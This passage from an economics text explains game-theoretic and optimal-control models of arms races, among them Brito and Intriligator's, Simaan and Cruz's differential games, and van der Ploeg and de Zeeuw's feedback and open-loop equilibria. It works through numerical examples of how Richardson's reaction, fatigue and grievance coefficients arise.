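The reaction function shows why they stay so close together. Solving the steady-state condition for M at any level of R gives M = 33 + 0.987R for the country with r = 0.05 and M = 66 + 0.984R for the one with r = 0.02. Patience affects almost only the constant, which represents grievance in Richardson's equation. Smith reports that economists tended to account for the budget by adding income to Richardson's equations. Under these formulas, income alone would not be enough, because if two equally rich countries face the same rival, the one whose government looks further ahead has the larger constant. An analyst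 could easily mistake that larger constant for hostility.

### Why an equilibrium exists

With less convenient utility functions, one cannot solve directly for the two stocks, so Brito and Intriligator needed a general argument that a resting point exists. The argument starts from an upper limit on each country's stock. A country that spent its entire output on weapons would add Y a year and lose bM to wear, so its stock would stop growing at M = Y/b, which is 10,000 weapons in the example. Since every country keeps some output for consumption, its best steady stock is always below this limit, however many weapons its rival has.

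If each stock in a pair within the two limits is replaced with the best reply to the other, the new pair also lies within the limits. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem covers rules of this kind. If a rule sends every point of a rectangle to a point in the same rectangle, without jumps, at least one point stays where it is. (For example, if someone drops a map of a park on the ground inside the park, one spot on the map lies exactly above the place it represents.) At that point, each country already holds its best reply, so the pair is an equilibrium.

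The argument fails if a country's best reply does not exist or jumps, which depends on the weapons. Brito had assumed diminishing returns: each weapon a country adds improves its security less than the one before, and each weapon its enemy adds does more harm than the one before. The missile-war equations do not fully support this. An attacker wastes some warheads on empty silos. A country that starts with more missiles has a smaller share of empty silos at any point in the war, so each incoming warhead is more likely to hit a silo that still holds a missile. This drawback shrinks as the stock grows, so an additional missile can be worth slightly more to a country with many missiles than to one with few.

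Brito and Intriligator avoided the difficulty by placing weaker conditions on their index. It must rise with a country's own stock and fall with its rival's, but the other conditions apply only when stocks are large. By then, the extra benefit of numbers must have faded, and so must any effect of the rival's missiles on the usefulness of a country's next missile. Otherwise, a country facing a huge arsenal might decide that one more missile was pointless and spend the money on consumption. Brito and Intriligator showed that an index built from the values of the best war plans meets these conditions. The proof covers only the upper range of stocks, where the best reply rises with the rival's arms, so it does not establish how lightly armed countries would respond to each other.

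### Stability and the rival's next move

Two countries may have an equilibrium and still move away from it after a small disturbance. Brito and Intriligator proved stability only for myopic adjustment, in which each country constantly revises its long-term plan as if its rival's current weapons stock would never change. It is odd to assume that a government would plan its own weapons decades ahead without anticipating any change in its rival's.

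Under this behaviour, a country with fewer weapons than its best reply builds up, and one with more runs its stock down. Brito and Intriligator drew both countries' best replies in a diagram and concluded that the stocks return to the point where the curves cross. As with Richardson's lines, this requires the product of the two slopes at the crossing to be below 1. Resource limits eventually flatten both curves, so at least one crossing will normally meet this condition. If the curves cross three times, the middle crossing is unstable, and a small change in the stocks there moves both countries to a much higher or much lower level of arms.

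In the example the curves are straight and cross once, with slopes of 0.987, so the equilibrium is stable. The model also supplies the speed of adjustment u, which the budget example had to assume. Let m and p be small distances of the stock and the shadow price from their steady values while the rival stands still. The equations for M and q then become

dm/dt = −0.1m + 562,500p, dp/dt = 0.000002m + 0.15p

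Their solutions have one part that shrinks at a rate of 1.04 a year and another that grows at 1.09. The fourth condition excludes the growing part, so u = 1.04. Near equilibrium, each country therefore follows Richardson's equation with a = 1.04 and k = 1.03. Both coefficients now come from the discount rate, the wear on weapons and the weight on security.

The coefficients are so close together that the race ends very slowly. Two countries that start with no weapons each add fewer than 40 a year at first, because each aims to be only slightly ahead of the other's current stock. They take about 50 years to get halfway to 2500. Someone who watched them for two decades would see both sides' arms rise steadily and could hardly tell this race from one without an equilibrium.

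Real governments do try to predict their rivals. Brito and Intriligator acknowledged that if countries use current stocks and their rate of change to forecast future stocks, and plan investment on that basis, "the stability of the equilibrium is in question". They did not work the case out, but a simple version shows the danger. Suppose that each country arms against the stock its rival would have in τ years if it kept building at its present pace:

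dM/dt = u[33 + 0.987(R + τ dR/dt) − M]

Suppose τ is two years and both countries happen to build 10 weapons a year faster than before. Each expects its rival to have 20 more weapons than it would otherwise have had, so it wants about 19.7 more itself. With an adjustment speed u of 1.04, it raises its building rate by about 20.6 weapons a year. The initial increase of 10 has led to one of more than 20, which then leads to one of more than 40. If τ were six months, the first response would be only about 5, and later responses would shrink toward zero. Responses grow when uτ times the slope is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. Here it equals 1 when τ is a little under one year. Countries that adjust at a quarter of the speed could safely extrapolate almost four years ahead.

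Economists had already studied this problem in markets, where buyers and sellers act on the prices they expect. Enthoven and Arrow (1956), in *A Theorem on Expectations and the Stability of Equilibrium*, showed that a stable system of markets can remain stable when people extrapolate price movements to some extent. Arrow and Nerlove (1958), in *A Note on Expectations and Stability*, found that markets are also stable under certain circumstances when people form their expectations adaptively from past prices. A defence ministry with adaptive expectations would move its estimate of the rival's stock part of the way towards each new intelligence report. In the arms example, its estimate would always lag behind the rival's actual stock, which delays the approach to 2500 weapons but never makes the equilibrium unstable.

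Better forecasts need not destabilize the race either. If both countries start disarmed and correctly foresee each other's whole build-up, each knows that its rival will keep pace and that security will stay at 100. A weapon's yearly contribution is then always 0.0002, and its shadow price never changes. From the first day, each country consumes 750 and builds 250 weapons a year, and it gets halfway to 2500 weapons in about seven years instead of 50. Both countries still end up with the same stocks, but they start giving up consumption for weapons much earlier.

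The two-year forecast is therefore dangerous because it extends a trend that the rival will not keep up. But even the correct forecast treats the rival's build-up as a fixed schedule. A country that expected its own purchases to change that schedule would have another reason to buy more or fewer weapons. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (1990) examined this incentive in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of Competitive Arms Accumulation*, for countries that can monitor each other's stocks.

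### Does the budget or the choice stop the race?

Richardson expected a runaway race to lead to war, though Smith notes that it could in principle lead to bankruptcy. Neither happens in Brito's model. The limit Y/b rules out a runaway race, and it applies to any country with a fixed output and weapons that wear out, whether its government chooses rationally or follows Richardson's rule mechanically.

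Choice determines how far below the limit the race stops, and the answer may be not very far. In the utility function used so far, security becomes infinitely precious as M − R + 100 approaches zero. Replace it with one in which even a badly outgunned country attaches only a finite value to the next weapon:

U = ln C − 0.2e^(−(M − cR)/1000)

Here c is, as before, the number of weapons a country needs to offset one of its rival's. With c = 1, each country again has 2500 weapons and a consumption of 750. With c = 1.2, each has about 8680 weapons and a consumption of about 132, because upkeep takes 87 per cent of output. This case meets all of Brito and Intriligator's conditions for a finite equilibrium that is stable under myopic adjustment, but people in either country would be little better off than in a runaway arms race.

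An observer would also have had trouble predicting that the buildup would stop, because a straight line fitted to the early years misses the later fall in the slope of the reaction functions. When the two countries have few weapons, each function's slope is about 1.09, and Richardson's test at that stage indicates growth without limit. As consumption becomes scarce, the countries grow more reluctant to match each other, and the slope has fallen to 0.68 by the time they reach 8680.

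The limit is also not enough on its own to produce an equilibrium. If c = 1.2 in the original logarithmic utility function, security at equal stocks is 100 − 0.2M, which reaches zero at 500 weapons each. Below that level each country still wants more weapons than the other, and above it the logarithm is undefined. Even if the two countries could afford 10,000 weapons each, they would have no equilibrium below that limit. Brito and Intriligator avoid such cases by requiring utility to be well behaved at every level of security, which amounts to assuming that no government is ever so insecure that it would give up everything else for one more missile.

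The limit depends on b and Y, and it is higher when weapons last longer. In the logarithmic example with c = 1, reducing wear from 10 per cent a year to 1 per cent raises the limit from 10,000 to 100,000. Each country then ends up with 70,000 weapons and consumes 300 instead of 750, because a more durable weapon is a better buy. If weapons never wore out and cost nothing to keep, there would be no limit.

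Economic growth also raises weapon stocks. In the same example, doubling output to 2000 leaves consumption at 750 and increases each stock from 2500 to 12,500. All the extra output goes into weapons because the two countries' weapons cancel each other out, so neither country ever gets enough security. The result would be less extreme if the utility functions made richer people care more about consumption, but the stocks have no fixed upper limit while Y keeps growing. *Arms build‐up and arms race in optimal economic growth* models two economies that build weapons while growing along a steady path, and finds that a defence sector is compatible with growth but that a tight arms race can harm it. Such a race slows the rise in output that would have paid for more weapons.

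## Simaan and Cruz's arms race as a differential game

In Brito's model, each country assumes that its rival's build-up follows a fixed schedule. In 1975 M. Simaan and J. B. Cruz, control theorists at the University of Illinois, published two papers in which each country expects its rival to respond to its arms purchases. In both, they derive equations of Richardson's form.

Simaan and Cruz used the theory of differential games. De Zeeuw (2024) writes in *A Crash Course in Differential Games and Applications* that the theory began in the early 1950s with military problems in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Around 1970 it spread to games in which both sides can gain or lose together, as they can in an arms race.

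### The two papers

Simaan and Cruz (1975), in *Formulation of Richardson's Model of Arms Race from a Differential Game Viewpoint*, model an arms race between two nations in continuous time. Cruz (1975) summarizes the model in *Survey of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Games*. Each nation's arms level follows a differential equation, and each nation chooses its arms spending to minimize a quadratic function of arms levels, spending and consumption. The solution is a Nash equilibrium in feedback rules.

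Simaan and Cruz found that the best spending rules are linear in the arms levels. Once these rules replace the spending terms, the equations contain no choices, and Cruz presents the result as a way of explaining Richardson's model. An earlier version, for a 1973 Princeton conference, was titled *A Differential Game Example of Armament Reduction*.

In the other paper, *Nash Equilibrium Strategies for the Problem of Armament Race and Control*, Simaan and Cruz (1975) divide the race into stages, much like a series of yearly budgets. They show that quadratic costs and feedback rules again lead to Richardson's structure. They add a procedure for computing the rules from recursive equations, and suggest using it to determine or predict Richardson's coefficients. They also propose policy uses for the model.

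### One period

The following one-period example, which comes from neither paper, shows why quadratic costs lead to linear rules.

A country holds M weapons and its rival R. Ten per cent of the country's weapons wear out each period and it buys Z new ones, so its next stock is M′ = 0.9M + Z. As before, c is the number of its own weapons it needs to offset one of its rival's. It would like its next stock to be 40 more than it needs to offset the rival's current stock, and it chooses Z to minimize

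(M′ − cR − 40)² + 3Z²

The first term is the penalty for missing the target. Because this term is squared, a shortfall of 20 is four times as bad as one of 10. The second term is the cost of investment, which also quadruples when investment doubles.

At the best choice, a small change in Z leaves the total cost unchanged. The first term changes at a rate of 2(M′ − cR − 40) and the second at 6Z, so these must add up to zero. Both are linear because the slope of a square is a straight line. Solving for Z gives

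Z = (cR + 40 − 0.9M)/4

The country works out how far it would fall short if it bought nothing, and buys a quarter of that amount. Its stock then changes by

M′ − M = 0.25cR − 0.325M + 10

This is Richardson's equation in discrete time, with a reaction coefficient of 0.25c, a fatigue coefficient of 0.325 and a grievance term of 10.

If two such countries have c = 0.9, both stocks settle at 10/(0.325 − 0.225) = 100. Each country then buys 10 weapons a period to replace those that wear out, and stays 30 short of its target. With c = 1.2, both stocks settle at 400, and each country buys 40 weapons a period and stays 120 short. With c = 1.4, reaction outweighs fatigue, and both stocks grow without limit, eventually by 2.5 per cent a period.

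### A quadratic cost is not a budget limit

The race can run away even though the cost of investment rises steeply, because the harm from falling short rises just as steeply. When both stocks are large and both double, the shortfall roughly doubles, and so does the benefit of another weapon. If the country also doubles its investment, the cost of the last weapon it buys doubles too. The benefit and cost therefore stay in the same balance, and the race doesn't slow.

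Suppose each country produces 500 units a period and a weapon takes one unit to make. If both start with no weapons and c = 1.4, each has nearly 4000 weapons after 97 periods. The rule then requires 508 new weapons, more than the country can produce even if it consumes nothing. This cannot happen in Brito's model, because consumption becomes more and more valuable as it approaches zero. Simaan and Cruz include consumption in their costs, but a quadratic term in consumption has a finite slope even at zero, so a sufficiently large threat can outweigh it. A modeller who wants a budget limit has to impose it separately.

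The weight on investment still affects whether a race runs away. With a general weight γ in place of the 3 in the example, two identical countries reach an equilibrium only if c is below 1 + 0.1γ, where 0.1 is the rate of wear. With γ = 3, the limit is 1.3. Costlier weapons and faster wear both raise the limit, because each country has to spend more to keep the stock it already has.

Quadratic costs therefore do not guarantee stability. Cruz reports that no general stability result existed for infinite-horizon games, but that there were sufficient conditions for particular classes of game, and he cites the arms-race paper as an example.

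### Looking two periods ahead

A country that plans only one period ahead ignores the later service of its weapons. To plan for two periods, it starts with the last one. There its best rule is the one above. Putting that rule back into the cost gives the lowest cost it can achieve from any pair of stocks:

0.75(cR + 40 − 0.9M)²

This cost is again quadratic. One period earlier, the country adds it to that period's cost. The sum is still quadratic, so the best rule is still linear. The same step works for any number of periods, which is how recursive equations can produce the rules in a multistage game.

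The coefficients change, however. With c = 0.9 and no discounting, the rule for the first of the two periods leads to

M′ − M = 0.277R − 0.377M + 16.75

Each country now reacts more strongly to its rival and has a larger constant term, because a weapon it buys today will also be useful in the following period. If both countries plan two periods ahead in every period but carry out only the first step of each plan, their stocks settle at 167.5 instead of 100. With c = 1.2, the equilibrium of 400 disappears, and both stocks eventually grow by about 2.7 per cent a period.

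The two-period plan also shows that the coefficients can depend on how much time is left. If the game really ended after the second period, each country would use the two-period rule in the first period and the one-period rule in the second. Richardson's constant coefficients suit a race with no foreseeable end.

With three periods, a country must also consider how its purchase in the first affects what its rival buys in the second, and so how many weapons it will face in the third. It has to predict the rival's rule for buying weapons as well as the number of weapons the rival will have.

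### The value function and the Riccati equations

A game with no last period cannot be solved by working backwards from the end, so the standard method is to guess the form of the solution and check that it works. The steps below follow van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's solution of an arms race in continuous time, in slightly different notation.

As in Brito's model, dM/dt = Z − bM, where b is the rate of wear. Each country pays a cost of (M − cR − L)² + γZ² a year, where L is the lead it would like to have, and discounts future costs at rate r. Let V(M, R) be the lowest total cost that a country can achieve from the current stocks onwards, given the rival's rule. This is the value function. It must satisfy

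rV = min over Z of [(M − cR − L)² + γZ² + V_M(Z − bM) + V_R(Z_R − bR)]

Here Z_R is the rival's investment, and V_M and V_R are the changes in V when the country or its rival, respectively, has one more weapon. The left side is the interest on the total cost. The right side contains this year's cost and the change in V as the two stocks change. The equation rests on what de Zeeuw calls the principle of optimality, under which a country that reconsiders its plan later, with the stocks it then has, finds no reason to change it.

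1. Guess that V is quadratic, as it was in the two-period example:

   V = P₁M² + 2P₂MR + P₃R² + 2P₄M + 2P₅R + P₆

2. Find the best investment. The terms containing Z are γZ² and V_M Z, so the best choice satisfies 2γZ = −V_M. The country buys weapons until the cost of the last one equals the shadow price of a weapon, which is −V_M because V is a cost. Under the guess, V_M = 2(P₁M + P₂R + P₄), so

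   Z = −(P₁M + P₂R + P₄)/γ

   This is linear in both stocks. If the rival is identical, its rule is the same with M and R exchanged.

3. Put both rules back into the equation for V. Every term is now a square, a product, a multiple of one stock or a constant. The two sides can be equal at every pair of stocks only if the coefficients of each kind of term match. For M² this requires

   rP₁ = 1 − P₁²/γ − 2bP₁ − 2P₂²/γ

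The 1 comes from the cost of missing the target, P₁²/γ from the country's own investment, and 2bP₁ from wear. The last term appears because the rival's investment depends on M. It would be absent if the rival's weapons followed a fixed schedule.

4. Do the same for MR and R². The three conditions are

   (r + 2b)P₁ = 1 − (P₁² + 2P₂²)/γ

   (r + 2b)P₂ = −c − (2P₁P₂ + P₂P₃)/γ

   (r + 2b)P₃ = c² − (P₂² + 2P₁P₃)/γ

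These are coupled Riccati equations. In a Riccati equation, the rate of change of an unknown depends on its square. Here the rates of change are zero because the game has no end. In a game with a last date, the P's change over time and one solves for them backwards from that date. When the two countries differ, there are six equations, three for each. They are coupled because each country's equations contain the other's coefficients, so neither country can work out its own rule alone. The remaining numbers, P₄ to P₆, then follow from simpler equations.

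Mathematicians still use this method. Cohen and Jian (2026), in *Quantitative Comparison of Closed- and Open-Loop Linear-Quadratic N-Player Differential Games*, also start from a quadratic guess and reduce a game with many players to coupled Riccati equations. A quadratic guess does not ensure that such equations have a usable solution, so Cohen and Jian have to prove that one exists. Their proof applies to a large number of players who affect one another only weakly, which is far from the case of two superpowers that arm mainly against each other.

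### Richardson's coefficients from aims and costs

Substituting the linear rule into dM/dt = Z − bM gives

dM/dt = −(P₂/γ)R − (b + P₁/γ)M − P₄/γ

P₂ is normally negative, so this is Richardson's equation with k = −P₂/γ, a = b + P₁/γ and g = −P₄/γ.

The formulas are simplest when c = 1, so that only the difference between the two stocks matters. Then P₁ = P₃ = P and P₂ = −P, and all three Riccati equations reduce to

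3P²/γ + (r + 2b)P = 1

Suppose r = 0.05, b = 0.10, γ = 4 and each country wants a lead of L = 40. The solution is P = 1, since 3/4 + 0.25 = 1. Reaction is therefore k = 1/4 = 0.25, and fatigue is a = 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35. Grievance is g = L/(P + γ(r + b)) = 40/1.6 = 25. Both stocks settle at 25/(0.35 − 0.25) = 250.

An analyst can now work out how changes in a government's aims or costs would affect the arms race. If both countries wanted a lead of 80 instead of 40, grievance would double to 50 and the stocks would settle at 500, with reaction and fatigue unchanged. If weapons became cheaper and γ fell from 4 to 2, reaction would rise to 0.37, fatigue to 0.47 and grievance to 38.6, and the stocks would settle at about 386.

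As in the budget example, the fatigue coefficient partly measures the speed of adjustment. It rises here because each country closes any gap faster when weapons cost it less, not because either is more tired of the race.

Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw nevertheless offered their model as a more satisfactory foundation for Richardson's equations. In it, the burden of arming is the consumption and leisure a household loses when its government taxes it to pay for weapons. The weight γ in the example is not derived from anything like this, so an analyst would still have to find its value. The similarity of form also limits what can be learned from spending data, because linear equations that fit well may describe states that react automatically or states that choose strategically.

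### Advice to a nation, and aid to its allies

Simaan and Cruz intended the multistage model for practical use. They thought it could guide a nation's decisions in an arms race and help a large nation assess the economic and military aid it gives to smaller nations that are arming against each other.

A country that recalculates its equilibrium rule halfway through the race arrives at the same rule, an advantage Cruz describes for feedback Nash strategies in general. But the rule is good advice only if the rival follows its own equilibrium rule, and a government can't ensure that.

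As in the budget example, both countries would be better off if neither had any weapons. In the continuous-time example, each country's yearly cost would fall from 40² + 4 × 25² = 4100 to 40² = 1600. Cruz notes that players who form a coalition may gain by leaving a Nash equilibrium. With three nations, two could also combine against the third. Moriarty's *Differential Game Theory Applied to a Model of the Arms Race* (1984) compared five solution concepts for a three-nation version of Richardson's model: minimax, Nash, Pareto and two that allow coalitions.

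A government might instead try to lead, by announcing its arms programme and letting its rival adapt. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, and Cruz recommends considering it whenever a player can declare its strategy in advance. But the leader will generally want to revise its plan once the follower has adapted to it, so a rival that understands this incentive has little reason to believe the announcement. According to de Zeeuw, Simaan and Cruz had already shown in 1973 that this incentive arises for plans fixed at the start, and the discovery had a great effect on economics. Kydland and Prescott applied the idea to government policy in 1977, work that contributed to their Nobel prize in 2004.

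The one-period example can show why aid is hard to assess without a model. Suppose that c = 0.9 and a large ally pays part of one country's costs, which reduces that country's weight on investment from 3 to 1. The recipient's stock rises from 100 to about 142. Its rival, which receives no aid, responds by raising its own stock from 100 to about 129. The recipient becomes safer by its own standard, since its shortfall drops from 30 to 14, but the rival's shortfall rises from 30 to 39.

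With c = 1.2, the same aid has a much larger effect. Without aid, both countries' stocks settle at 400. If each country has an ally that pays part of its costs, the limit on c falls from 1.3 to 1.1, and both stocks eventually grow by 5 per cent a period. Aid to only one country also removes the equilibrium, but growth is then very slow. A donor who looked only at the recipient's needs would miss this, because whether an equilibrium exists depends on both countries' coefficients. Ferejohn (1976), in *On the effects of aid to nations in arms races*, studied aid using Richardson's model itself.

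### Knowing what the rival wants

Feedback rules require each country to know the current stocks. Cruz's definition of a Nash equilibrium in a dynamic game also requires each player to know how the stocks evolve and what every player's cost function is. A defence ministry may be able to count missiles from satellite photographs, but the photographs do not show how large a lead the other government wants.

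In the one-period example this does not matter, because the country reacts only to the rival's current stock. Once it plans two periods ahead, it has to predict the rival's next purchase. Suppose c = 0.9, both countries have 100 weapons and both want a margin of 40. If each knows the other's goal, each buys 16.75 weapons in the first period. If one wrongly believes that the other wants a margin of 100, it buys about 19.7. The rival then faces a larger stock than it expected and has to work out whether its opponent made a mistake or wants a larger margin than it thought.

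McGuire had doubted that analysts could infer Soviet preferences from past Soviet choices, and that doubt applies more strongly to a model that needs the rival's whole cost function than to his own. Yamaguchi (山口), in *軍縮の微分ゲームモデル*, a Japanese paper on disarmament as a differential game, points out that countries differ in how transparent they are, so it is hard in practice to assume even that each sees the other's weapons. Cruz also describes strategies for players who observe the stocks only at certain dates, which is closer to how a government receives intelligence reports. These strategies usually lead to different costs from those of continuous observation.

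### Negative weapons and excessive security

A linear rule gives answers even in cases where it no longer makes sense. In the one-period example, a country with 500 weapons and an unarmed rival would have 450 left after wear but want only 40. Its investment would be (40 − 450)/4 = −102.5, so it would scrap more than 100 working weapons. The formula penalizes scrapping them as much as buying the same number. It also penalizes surplus security, because the square of a surplus equals the square of an equal shortfall.

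Stocks can become negative too. If two countries with c = 0.9 were each content to be 40 weapons behind, the equations would put their equilibrium at −100. A modeller can forbid negative stocks, but the best rule then has a kink where the limit takes effect, and a single quadratic value function no longer fits. De Zeeuw notes that in some games one can solve the equations without the limit first and check afterwards that no stock has gone below zero.

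Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw suggest another way to avoid negative stocks, by assuming that the first unit of arms spending has zero marginal cost, as it does with the term γZ². Any country that falls short of its target will then buy at least a few weapons. The assumption therefore rules out the outcome in the illustration of Brito's model, where two impatient countries stayed disarmed because even the first weapon was not worth its price.

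These faults matter less if the quadratic costs are only an approximation, as Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw present theirs. The approximation may be good near an equilibrium where both sides have plenty of weapons. It is unreliable for nearly complete disarmament or a runaway arms race, because both are far from any such equilibrium.

### More than one equilibrium

The quadratic equation in the continuous-time example, 3P²/4 + 0.25P = 1, has two solutions, P = 1 and P = −4/3. The second can be ruled out because it would make a country's total cost negative whenever the two stocks were far apart, and the cost is a sum of squares, which can't be negative. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw similarly find several solutions to their Riccati equations and keep the only one for which the value function has the right curvature.

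A harder problem is that the best rules need not be linear. A linear rule is the best reply to a linear rule, but the best reply to a curved rule may also be curved. De Zeeuw explains that in a game without an end, many functions can satisfy the equation for V because it has no boundary condition, meaning no date or stock at which V is known in advance. In a game about international pollution, some curved rules bring the stock of pollution close to the level the countries would choose together, if they are patient. Later work showed that this holds only for certain starting levels of pollution.

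Yamaguchi finds the same for weapons. In his model, two countries both dislike their combined number of weapons. If they have the same preferences and are patient enough, curved rules can bring that total close to the cooperative level without a treaty. But the model has many such equilibria, and Yamaguchi notes that it does not determine which one the countries should choose. In both games the players share a single stock. Simaan and Cruz's nations have two stocks and opposed interests in them, so the result may not apply to their model.

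If it does, the same aims and costs could produce several different races, and Richardson's coefficients would describe only the linear one. Fixing a last period can avoid this, because a country working backwards from it, as in the two-period example, finds a single linear rule at each step as long as that step's equations have a single solution. But governments rarely know when an arms race will end, and a modeller who picks an end date to get a unique answer also changes the coefficients.

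## Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw: how observing the rival changes the result

The economists Frederick van der Ploeg and Aart de Zeeuw circulated their arms race model as a memorandum in 1987 and published it in 1990. They solved it twice, first with plans fixed in advance, as in Brito's model, and then with rules that respond to the rival, as in Simaan and Cruz's. Any difference between the results therefore comes from whether the countries can observe each other's weapons. When they can, they end up with fewer weapons and are better off.

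### A market economy and a planned one

In the West, a household decides how much to work and consumes what it earns after tax. The government pays for weapons with a lump-sum tax. In the East, a planner chooses consumption, work and weapons directly. Because the Western tax doesn't depend on how much the household works, it doesn't change the reward for an extra hour of work, and the household chooses the same consumption and leisure that a planner would. With the same technology and preferences, both governments therefore face the same trade-off, in which more weapons mean less consumption and less leisure.

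Utility also depends on defence. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw assume a defence index that rises with a country's own stock and falls with its rival's, and that stays the same if both stocks grow by the same amount. To get explicit solutions, they replace utility with a quadratic approximation. In the notation already used for Simaan and Cruz, with c = 1 and the first unit of spending costing nothing at the margin, each country then pays a yearly cost of

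(M − R − L)² + γZ²

Both countries want a lead of L, so at least one must be disappointed.

The memorandum has formulas but no numerical example. The following figures use the earlier values of 0.05 for the discount rate r, 0.10 for wear b, 4 for γ and 40 for L.

### Three outcomes

Suppose first that the two countries cooperate, with equal weight on the welfare of each. Their combined cost of missing the desired lead is

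(M − R − L)² + (R − M − L)² = 2(M − R)² + 2L²

If the stocks are equal, their size does not affect this sum. The best joint plan for two equally armed countries is a moratorium, in which neither buys weapons and the existing ones wear out. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw regard this outcome as unsustainable because each country could gain by buying a few weapons while the other kept to the agreement.

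In the open-loop equilibrium, each country knows the initial stocks and can work out its rival's plan, but it cannot respond if the rival departs from it. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw point out that the same solution applies if each country can see its own weapons but not the other's.

At equal stocks, one more weapon lowers a country's yearly cost by 2L, or 80. Allowing for discounting and wear, the weapon is worth 80/0.15 = 533 over its life. The last weapon bought costs 2γZ, or 8Z. Each country therefore buys 533/8 = 66.7 weapons a year, and both stocks settle at 667. In general,

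Z = L/[γ(r + b)]

In the feedback equilibrium, the rule found earlier has a reaction coefficient k of 0.25, and both stocks settle at 250. Investment at equal stocks is now

Z = L/[γ(r + b + k)]

The only difference between the formulas is k, which is positive, so countries that observe each other always invest less.

| Outcome | Weapons bought a year by each | Eventual stock of each | Yearly cost to each |
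|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Feedback equilibrium | 25 | 250 | 4,100 |
| Open-loop equilibrium | 66.7 | 667 | about 19,400 |

Security is the same in all three rows because the stocks are equal. If both countries start disarmed, each invests the amount in the table from the first day onward, so the costs in the last column apply throughout the race, not only after the stocks have settled.

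Countries can move from one equilibrium to the other without agreeing on numbers. If two countries with 667 weapons each gained a clear view of each other's arsenals, both would immediately cut their purchases from 66.7 to 25 a year. As weapons wore out, each arsenal would fall halfway from 667 to 250 in about seven years. This is what van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw mean when they say that monitoring would lead to "some unilateral disarmament".

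### Provocation as a cost

Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw attribute the result to the rival's response. A new weapon makes the rival less secure, so the rival buys more weapons, which takes away part of the security the new weapon provided. Their equations support this explanation, and the example shows how large the effect can be.

For as long as an extra weapon lasts, the rival buys 0.25 more weapons a year in response. Each of these initially does the first country 80 of harm a year, but the harm shrinks as the weapon wears out and as the rival, already having it, buys fewer others. The total harm from each is 80/(0.05 + 0.10 + 0.25) = 200. The first country's extra weapon therefore brings a yearly benefit of 80 and a yearly harm of 0.25 × 200 = 50. The net benefit of 30 is three-eighths of the original 80, and investment falls in the same proportion, from 66.7 to 25.

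In Richardson's equations, by contrast, a stronger reaction raises arms stocks. Two identical countries with positive grievances each settle at a stock of g/(a − k), if they settle at all. With fatigue a = 0.35 and grievance g = 25, raising the reaction coefficient k from 0.25 to 0.30 doubles both stocks, from 250 to 500. This assumes that a and g don't change.

In the feedback equilibrium, fatigue a equals b + k, so a − k is always 0.10 and the reaction coefficient k drops out of the denominator in the formula for the long-run stocks. Grievance equals (L/γ)/(r + b + k), which falls as k rises. Suppose both governments become more sensitive to changes in the military balance but still value the next weapon as much as before when stocks are equal. If this raises k from 0.25 to 0.30, grievance falls from 25 to 22.2, and the stocks settle at 222 instead of 250. Each government arms less because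 it knows that its weapons would provoke a stronger response from the other.

An analyst who looked only at spending could easily miss the difference between the two equilibria. If the stocks start out unequal, the open-loop plans also trace a path that fits Richardson's equation, with a reaction coefficient of about 0.30 and a grievance of 66.7. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw think this should not be called a reaction, since neither country can see anything to react to. The analyst might also mistake a larger constant for hostility, though the countries have the same aims in both equilibria and only what they can observe differs.

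### Looking ahead without expecting a response

Foresight about one's own weapons makes a weapon more attractive, as in the two-period example, while foresight about the rival's response makes it less attractive. Bar-El, Kagan and Tishler (2009), in *Short-term versus long-term military planning*, studied the first effect alone. In their model, governments choose between planning one five-year period at a time and fixing a plan for the whole horizon at the start. The long-term planner takes the rival's decisions into account, but its plan is open-loop.

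In van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's simplest case, two identical countries get the same security from both kinds of planning, because security depends on the ratio of their weapon stocks. Long-term planners buy more weapons and leave less for civilian services, so their citizens are worse off.

Bar-El and colleagues then used data on Israeli and Syrian budgets, growth and weapons prices in a more detailed version of the model to calculate each country's discounted utility over 25 years.

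| Who plans for the long term | Israel's utility | Syria's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 37.5 | 10.3 |
| Israel only | 43.1 | 6.9 |
| Syria only | 28.7 | 11.2 |
| Both | 31.1 | 7.9 |

Each country does better by planning ahead, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. The figures come from a model of what the two governments want, so they don't measure what either gained or lost. Bar-El and colleagues report that the pattern holds for a wide range of values around their chosen parameters.

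They cite van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's ranking but suggest that the choice between open-loop and feedback equilibria may not be critical, since the two have similar properties. The equations do look similar, but in the example the open-loop stock is 2.7 times the feedback stock. Planning decades ahead favours buying more weapons, and a government that does so without considering how its purchases affect its rival misses a reason to buy fewer.

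### Which defence index the result needs

The ranking disappears in two special cases that van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw discuss. If neither country wants a lead (L = 0), both stop investing whether or not they can observe each other. If the defence index is linear, so that each additional weapon is worth the same whatever the balance, a country has no reason to respond to its rival's purchases. The reaction coefficient is then zero and the two equilibria coincide. The result therefore depends on governments caring more about the next weapon when they are behind than when they are ahead.

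The result also depends on equal increases cancelling out. With c = 1, fatigue exceeds reaction by exactly the rate of wear, so the race can't escalate without limit. Allowing c to differ from 1 in the same example gives the following stocks.

| Own weapons needed to offset one of the rival's, c | Open-loop stock of each | Feedback stock of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 250 | 187 |
| 1.0 | 667 | 250 |
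| 1.1 | no positive resting point | 237 |

Observing each other's weapon stocks helps the two countries most when c is high. They have no positive steady state once c reaches 1.06 if they can't observe these stocks, but still have one at c = 1.1 if they can. Stocks in that steady state are slightly lower than at c = 1, because each rival weapon does more harm at the higher c, which makes provoking the rival more harmful.

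Such calculations assume that aims and costs never change. Zou's (2025) working paper, *Strategic Arms Accumulation as a Stochastic Differential Game*, adds sudden jumps in how threatened or aggressive a country is. Zou finds that these shocks can undermine deterrence and set off explosive escalation. Past certain thresholds, the feedback solution grows without limit in a finite time. A jump in the desired lead could not cause such growth in van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model. If L doubled to 80, investment would double to 50 a year and the stocks would settle at 500. Explosive growth would require either a shock to something that affects the balance of reaction and fatigue, such as c, or different assumptions about what countries want.

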